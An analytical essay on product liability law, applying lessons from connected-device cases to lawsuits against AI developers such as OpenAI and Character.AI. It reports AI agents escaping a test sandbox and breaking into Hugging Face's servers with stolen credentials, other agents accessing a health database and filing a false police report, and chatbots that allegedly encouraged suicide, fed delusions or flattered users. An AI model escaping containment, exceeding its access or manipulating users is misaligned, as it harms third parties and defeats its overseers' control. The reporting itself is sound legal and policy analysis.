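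They found that rivals selling the same kind of device also introduced fewer new products, though the drop was about half as large. A lawsuit can therefore affect companies that were not sued, which makes it harder to measure the effect on Fiat Chrysler by comparing it with General Motors. They also found that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a case, because plaintiffs may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. That advice could delay the repair of a security flaw while attackers are using it, but Fiat Chrysler added secure gateways while the owners' case was still under way.

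The evidence remains mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews this literature and concludes that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. The contrast between aircraft and simple medical devices suggests that the effect depends on the product and on what regulators were already doing.

### When the company with money is a supplier

Having a solvent defendant to sue can drive suppliers out of a market. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. Suppliers of materials for other implants, such as heart valves, feared they could be sued too, and many stopped selling to implant makers. Implants brought them little revenue compared with their other markets, so leaving was the cheapest way to avoid the risk.

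*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measures the damage by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, the products at the center of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patenting by the suppliers did not fall, even at DuPont, so the companies that depended on them accounted for the lost innovation. The paper estimates the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the benefit to patients of any device failures avoided.

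In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later.

Connected devices also depend on suppliers with little at stake in any one product. A camera maker may use free software written by volunteers, who earn nothing from the camera and could stop publishing their code if people harmed by products that use it were able to sue them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids this by excluding free software that isn't supplied commercially. A camera maker that builds such software into its product is still liable if the software makes the product defective, so an injured owner can still sue the maker.

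### Forcing repairs or exposing facts

Liability can improve products directly, when a company fixes them to end or avoid a lawsuit, or indirectly, when a lawsuit reveals a danger and regulators or lawmakers respond with a rule. Even Polinsky and Shavell accept that publicity from lawsuits may do some good in this second way. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, argues in its *Fact Sheet* that without lawsuits NHTSA would never have learned about or investigated many dangerous defects that led to recalls.

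The security cases give the direct role more support, but most of it comes from the two repairs that Hyundai and Kia offered, and states rather than private plaintiffs obtained the second. Ring's compulsory login step followed a customer lawsuit, but it also followed many press reports.

There is little sign that liability played the indirect role. Researchers exposed the flaws in the Jeep, the pacemakers and Kia's website, and thieves publicized the weakness in Hyundai and Kia cars. California's password law followed Mirai, an attack for which no device maker is known to have paid. Older product cases may differ in how people discover the danger. A pattern of burns from a vaporizer may be visible only in the manufacturer's complaint files, which a court can order it to hand over. But a researcher can buy a camera or download its software and find the flaw without anyone's permission.

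Researchers cannot find out how long a company has known about a flaw. That information came out through a report to NHTSA in the Jeep case and an FDA inspection in the pacemaker case. The Jeep owners' lawyers also obtained internal evidence, but the public did not see all of it.

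## What this implies for AI developers

AI developers now face product liability suits from families, consumer protection suits from states, and a California suit over break-ins that OpenAI's software carried out. The device cases are a better guide to some of these suits than to others. An injured chatbot user resembles a Kia owner whose car was stolen, but a stranger harmed through an AI system faces some of the same problems as the botnet victims. None of the device cases resembles a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth.

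### Tesla's driver assistance as a bridge

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes while the driver supervises, so it is both a car part and software that acts by itself. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend.

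In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned a third of the blame to Tesla. It added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the driver-assistance system, and said it would appeal.

Buyers who say they overpaid have done worse than the Benavides family, who sued over a death and reached a jury. Californians sued Tesla for claiming that its cars had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not sue as a class because they could not show that every member had seen the claim (Scarcella, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*). The ruling did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. The plaintiffs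 in the Jeep case, who had also lost only money, struggled too.

The clearest changes to Tesla's Autopilot followed action by regulators. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for an over-the-air update with stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. By April 2024 the agency had counted 20 crashes in updated cars and was asking whether the update was good enough. In December 2025 a California administrative judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla faced a suspension of its license to sell cars in the state, and by February 2026 it had dropped the name from its marketing there.

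Tesla has announced no similar change in response to the $243 million Miami verdict in the Benavides suit. The award is about $120 for each of the two million recalled cars, which Tesla can afford once but not repeatedly. The suit also began before the recall, so it may have added to NHTSA's pressure on Tesla.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability requires a product, and courts have often treated software as a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) gives this as the main reason to doubt that strict liability will apply to language models.

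The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character.AI argued that strict liability did not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

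On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a design that encourages emotional dependence does so through what the chatbot writes. Conway also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. As Futurism reported, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

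The companies asked to appeal immediately, and Conway refused in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The ruling resembles those in the Hyundai and Kia cases, where the carmakers settled before anyone decided whether the design was defective.

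OpenAI is contesting the same question in California. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* describes the first wrongful death suit against the company. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed it in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Seven more suits followed on November 6, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In February 2026, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped the California cases for joint handling. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that design decisions,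 such as putting emotional closeness ahead of safety, are product defects.

A ruling that OpenAI's software is not a product would not end the cases against the company. In 2023, a California court ruled that social media platforms are not products but still let young users sue for negligence. Plaintiffs who sue for negligence have to show that the company was careless, which is harder without access to its internal records. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product.

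AI developers have also lost some of the protection that shielded social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot writes its own answers. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that courts had rejected the Section 230 defense for chatbots. In July 2026, a judge ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over false statements by its AI, according to *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026).

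### What the companies changed for young users

Both companies changed their products for teenagers while these cases were under way. The same test of dates applies as for the Jeep and the stolen Kias:

| Change | Date | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and parental controls | December 2024 | Garcia had sued in October, and Texas families had sued days earlier |
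| OpenAI launches parental controls | September 2025 | The Raines had sued in August, with heavy press coverage |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | More families had sued, the FTC had opened an inquiry, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots |
| OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | January 2026 | Seven more suits had followed, and California's law had just taken effect |
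| OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Florida had sued in June |

The strongest evidence for liability is OpenAI's launch of parental controls five weeks after the Raines sued. The company announced on the day of the suit that it was working on them. It may already have been developing them, but these steps followed the suit much more closely than anything in the Jeep case did.

The effects of lawsuits and publicity are especially hard to separate in the chatbot cases, because the suits created much of the publicity. Researchers exposed the flaws in the Jeep and the pacemakers, but outside researchers can't read a teenager's private conversations with a chatbot. The Raines found their son's chats after his death and quoted them in their complaint. Liability therefore had an indirect role in making the alleged harm public, which it largely lacked in the device cases.

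By late 2025, officials were also putting pressure on chatbot companies. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025) describes state attorneys general criticizing them that September while California's legislature considered its bill. When Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Meta was not a defendant in *Garcia* or *Raine*, but it announced parental controls for its own AI characters in October 2025, after press reports about how its chatbots talked to children. The suits probably sped up the first changes, but the later changes had too many possible causes to be credited to any single one.

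No one knows whether the changes reduced harm. Nobody publishes a count of chatbot-related injuries comparable to the insurers' count of stolen cars. A teenager can also avoid an age check by lying or by using another company's chatbot.

### What the states want from OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Two of the ten counts are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

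On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts, though the lawsuits share lawyers and long passages of text. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarize the main charge as unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage violence.

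Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving models unless the company can show that a model's goals match human values. This last demand goes far beyond what the FTC asked of D-Link or Ring.

OpenAI responds to the states' lawsuit in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", admits that no system is perfect, and wants policies that cover the whole industry.

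As in the FTC's camera cases, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. This is harder for an AI developer than for a maker of cheap cameras, because parents, schools and business customers ask about safety before they let people use a chatbot.

### When a user harms someone else

Strangers who sue an AI developer must overcome the same obstacle that defeated botnet victims, because someone else directly caused their harm. A woman sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, but the widow of one victim argues that it doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free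 Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Another federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The mother was a bystander, like a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit, but a judge let it continue in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

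It is easier to investigate whether harm was foreseeable in these cases than in the camera cases, because a chatbot company may have a record of a particular person describing a specific plan. A company that monitors its users' chats for signs of danger also learns more, which strengthens the argument that it should have acted. That could give companies a reason to monitor less closely, unless courts also hold them responsible for what a reasonable check would have found.

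OpenAI can lock a user out of ChatGPT, whereas Hyundai had no way to take the method of theft away from a thief. In a San Francisco stalking case, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce long, official-looking documents about her, which he sent to her friends, family and clients. OpenAI said it had suspended the accounts it identified and was improving how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A judge then ordered the company to keep the man's account locked and hand over copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

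Purely financial losses remain hard to recover through product liability. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that someone abused the legal process by using ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* notes that Nippon Life treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service, like a law firm, rather than as the maker of a defective product. That approach could avoid the dispute over what counts as a product, but the insurer would still have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty.

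### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest parallel to the device cases began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance, the same kind of claim that the cities brought against Hyundai and Kia. He also calls its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

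CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes Bonta's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and heavily edited messages.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions.

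The main obstacle in the cities' case is that a thief chose to steal each Kia. Bonta's case avoids this obstacle because no criminal acted between OpenAI's conduct and the harm to Hugging Face. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, also bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system, such as these agents, caused the harm autonomously. The suit does not depend on Hugging Face's losses, since an attorney general can ask a state court to stop a danger to the public.

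A victim suing for damages would have a harder time. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue, but it excludes claims for negligently designed software and mostly targets intentional break-ins. The victim could sue for negligence under state law, but staff time and lost business might count as pure economic loss. The claim would be much stronger if the intrusion destroyed equipment or shut down a hospital.

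Four advocacy groups filed a broader case days before California sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It lists other alleged acts by AI agents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the groups face a standing problem like the Jeep owners'. They are seeking an injunction but no damages.

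The dates limit what either suit can have achieved so far. OpenAI listed its new safeguards in its reply on the day California sued, so that suit did not cause them. Earlier official pressure may have helped, since a coalition of states had demanded information from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But OpenAI also had customers to reassure, and its agents had just broken out of its own test system, which gave it a reason to fix the system regardless of legal pressure.

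### Harm larger than the company

Damages can deter a company only up to what it can pay. Steven Shavell, who later co-wrote the case against product liability, analyzed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Character.AI, a small example, collapsed in October after suits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Later victims will have to compete with its other creditors or sue someone else.

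The problem is much worse for a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's power grid. To use invented figures, suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%.

| | For everyone | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $2 trillion | $50 billion |
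| Expected loss the precaution prevents (0.1% of the loss) | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Worth doing? | Yes | No |

The developer is negligent under the Hand formula, and in this example every victim sues and wins. It still saves money by skipping the precaution, because bankruptcy limits its loss to 2.5% of the harm. The developer would have to be worth $1 trillion before the precaution paid for itself. Even this calculation overstates a very valuable company's incentive to take the precaution, because much of its value is expected profits, which would vanish after a catastrophe and leave little for victims to collect.

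Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers strictly liable for harm from the distinctive dangers of advanced AI. If a system caused harm that the developer could pay for but nearly caused far greater harm, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of a harm too large for anyone to pay for or insure. The developer would then pay for that risk before such a harm occurred, while it still had money.

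Suppose the same precaution would also prevent 20 smaller break-ins, each causing $1 million in damage. Spreading the $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm over those 20 cases adds $100 million to the damages in each. Skipping the precaution would then cost the developer more than $2 billion, so it spends the $1 billion. Weil would add the most to damages where preventing the small harm would also have done the most to prevent the large one. The addition would be small for a chatbot's bad tax advice but might be large for an agent's escape from a sandbox.

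American law makes such awards difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive award against Tesla was less than five times its share of the compensation, but the awards in this example are 100 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's defenders can answer that the award reflects a risk the defendant created in this incident, but a court would have to accept that distinction.

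A deeper problem is that the right addition depends on an estimate of how much the precaution would lower the chance of catastrophe. It would be $10 million per case for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points and $1 billion for a reduction of a full point. Experts' estimates for AI differ by at least that much, and a jury would have to choose among them. The proposal also needs small accidents to come before large ones, but it would give developers more reason to hide the small ones, and outsiders cannot inspect experiments inside a laboratory to find them.

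Compulsory insurance would address the shortage of money more directly. American nuclear plants must each carry $500 million of private insurance, and together they share the cost of a larger accident up to about $16 billion. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But AI insurers would have almost no past losses on which to base their prices, and Claims Journal noted in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly interested in excluding AI from their policies. The nuclear scheme also covers far less than the worst possible accident would cost, so it closes only part of the gap in the table.

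In another paper, from 1984, Shavell compared liability with regulation, which sets rules before harm occurs. He found that liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape being sued. Both conditions apply to AI developers, who know far more about their models than any regulator and could not pay for a catastrophe. It makes sense to use regulation for catastrophic risks and liability for injuries that a company can pay for.

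In the device cases, rules worked best when they required something an official could check. For AI, an official could check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, or whether someone outside the team can shut an agent down. Nobody can yet check in the same way whether a model is "aligned".

### What users agree to

AI companies can also limit claims through their terms of service. OpenAI's December 2024 terms sent most disputes with American users to arbitration, a private hearing without a jury, and barred class actions. They also capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees.

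A recent car case shows how broadly a company may try to apply such terms. Owners of Hyundai Palisade SUVs sued over tow-hitch wiring that can catch fire, according to *Hyundai Loses 9th Circ. Bid To Arbitrate Palisade Liability Suit* (Capriel, 2026). They had ticked a box agreeing to arbitrate all disputes about "your Vehicle" in order to use Bluelink, the wireless service that lets them control the car from a phone. Hyundai argued that this agreement covered the wiring.

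In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument by two votes to one in *Hageman v. Hyundai Motor America* (2026). The majority reasoned that people who accept a free trial of a phone service would not expect to give up their right to sue over the rest of the car. Judge Danielle Forrest dissented because the contract defined "Vehicle" as the car. She would have enforced the clause but struck out its one-year deadline for claims, which bound only the owners. The decision does not bind other courts.

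This reasoning would help ChatGPT users less, because the terms they accept cover the service they say harmed them. Other arguments may work better. Minors can usually cancel contracts they have signed, and a shooting victim or a hacked company never agreed to the terms. It also matters which company is relying on the terms. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' claims against it into arbitration. The terms are therefore most likely to block claims by adults who lost money, which were already weak.

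### Where AI differs from cars and cameras

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, as Kia did when it repaired its website. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It did so within days of the release, after users complained and months before the Raines sued. These developers therefore cannot blame users for failing to install a repair, and Butler's proposed duty to patch would suit them better than it suits camera makers. The exception is a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot update the copies people already have, just as D-Link cannot replace an old router.

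Causation is easier to prove for people harmed by a chatbot than for botnet victims, because the chatbot's logs record what it wrote and when. But companies do not always produce such records willingly. In the Benavides case, a forensic expert had to recover crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

Most leading AI systems in the United States come from a few large companies with offices there, so a victim can find the company and collect a judgment. This gives victims a big advantage over those in the camera cases, but they lose it when a criminal uses a free model from abroad.

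The lack of a settled standard of care hurts plaintiffs, because AI developers have no common precaution like the immobilizer. CyberScoop reports testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions telling the models how to behave. OpenAI could cite this to show that its methods were normal. But Learned Hand rejected that kind of defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. He held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

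Two Senate bills from 2025 would push the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, which would settle the question OpenAI is fighting in San Francisco. It would also let injured people sue in federal court and restrict contract terms that waive those claims. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from many suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish how the systems work and where they fail. Neither bill would give a developer a reason to prevent harm so large that it could not pay the damages.
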